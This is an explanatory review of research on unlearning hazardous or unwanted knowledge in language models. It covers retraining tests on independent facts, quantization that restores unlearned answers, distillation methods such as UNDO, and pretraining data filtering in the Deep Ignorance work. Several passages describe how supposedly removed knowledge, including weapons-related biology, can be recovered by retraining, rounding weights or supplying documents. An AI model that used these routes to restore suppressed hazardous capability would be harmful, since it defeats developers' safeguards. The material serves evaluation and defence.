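Researchers collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. Then they divide the facts into five groups of 157, retrain the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. Learning when a treaty was signed can't teach a model when the World Health Organization began. If the retrained model gives the right year for the organization, that year must have been in its weights throughout, and the retraining only reversed a general tendency not to output such facts.

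Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning on a model that lacked the knowledge and one that still held it, using invented birthdays for invented people. The first model had never seen any of the birthdays. After retraining on some of them, it reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy on the rest, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The second model certainly still held the birthdays, because Deeb and Roger had taught them to the first half of its layers and then changed only the second half to make the model unlearn them. Its accuracy dropped to 35 per cent after unlearning, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83 per cent.

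They applied the test to Llama-3-8B after three kinds of unlearning: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on incorrect answers. Their measure was

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, provided the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. At 88 per cent, a model that scored 70 per cent before unlearning would score about 62 per cent after retraining. Both scores include lucky guesses, and subtracting them would put the share of recovered knowledge nearer four fifths. Retraining could still recover many of the forgotten facts when Deeb and Roger made the unlearning stronger, letting RMU reduce the model's accuracy on permitted material to 25 per cent.

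For the invented birthdays, however, which the model had learned in fine-tuning, recovery stayed below 35 per cent after gradient ascent with a retain loss and after training on incorrect answers. These two methods had removed nearly everything the test could detect. Only RMU still left most of the knowledge recoverable. This supports the suspicion that benchmarks built on fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU, make unlearning look more thorough than it is for pretrained knowledge.

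Passing this test wouldn't prove removal either. A method might hide each fact separately, so that retraining on some facts wouldn't reveal the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't easily assess whether a model has unlearned a skill such as programming.

### Knowledge that returns when the weights are rounded

Sometimes knowledge comes back without any training. Operators often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. If unlearning changed the weights by less than the size of the rounding, the quantized model is practically the same as the original model would be after quantization.

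Qian and colleagues tested this on questions that Llama-3.1-8B no longer answered after unlearning. Rounding restored 86 per cent of the direct answers lost through gradient ascent, 82 per cent of those lost through NPO and 39 per cent of those lost through a task vector. An operator could therefore undo the unlearning by accident. PALU, a newer method that makes the model uncertain about the first tokens of an answer, resisted recovery much better. At most 13 per cent of the answers returned in any of the three recovery tests, but PALU halved the model's score on a test of general reasoning. None of the six methods combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact general ability.

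### Training a fresh model on a suppressed one's outputs

One explanation for these failures is that the unlearned models don't resemble the retrained model closely enough. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with models small enough to train from scratch. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model further until its outputs matched those of the English-only model almost exactly, on Korean text as well as English.

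The bilingual model had unlearned Korean by any test of its answers. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model did. The same happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. So a model can pass a comparison with the retrained model and still hold the knowledge in its weights.

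A model that started from random weights and copied the same English-only outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher, is called *distillation*. Lee and colleagues then used teachers in which ordinary unlearning had merely suppressed the forget target. The student reads general text and learns to match the teacher's predictions, which no longer show the forbidden knowledge, and it has no old weights in which that knowledge could survive. These students were much harder to retrain than their teachers, and some came close to models trained on filtered data. The method works less well with a poor teacher. In arithmetic, students of a teacher unlearned with RMU had worse results, probably because that teacher had lost more of its permitted skills and kept more of the forbidden ones.

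Distillation into a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old weights only partly before the student learns from the teacher. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger $\alpha$ makes the unlearning more robust and the repair longer. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. Someone had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about all of it.

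The results were weaker on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. UNDO slowed relearning of the hazardous subjects in WMDP but lowered the MMLU score by about 5 per cent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data. A large developer could train on more. Many already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, and for them unlearning first would add little cost.

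### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to train the model on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, automated the removal of documents about weapons-related biology. Software first searched each document for terms on a list. More than 90 per cent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model trained as a classifier could then judge the rest. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

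The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document flagged by the word search, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They largely resisted learning the missing subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

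O'Brien and colleagues also tried something close to substitute completions. They had another model rewrite the biology papers with false content and added the results to the training data. This gave no clear advantage over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the test. Such clues are common. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, so a model with no knowledge of the subject could score well above the 25 per cent that researchers usually take as the sign of ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

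The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, as could happen when a model searches the web. Adding circuit breaking reduced this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. The experiment also covered only one well-defined subject and used models far smaller than current frontier models. Because filtering happens before pretraining, a developer can't use it to satisfy a later deletion request without training the model again.

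The ability to use supplied documents may be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one filtered model for everyone and give only trusted users, such as vetted biologists, access to a database of the missing material.
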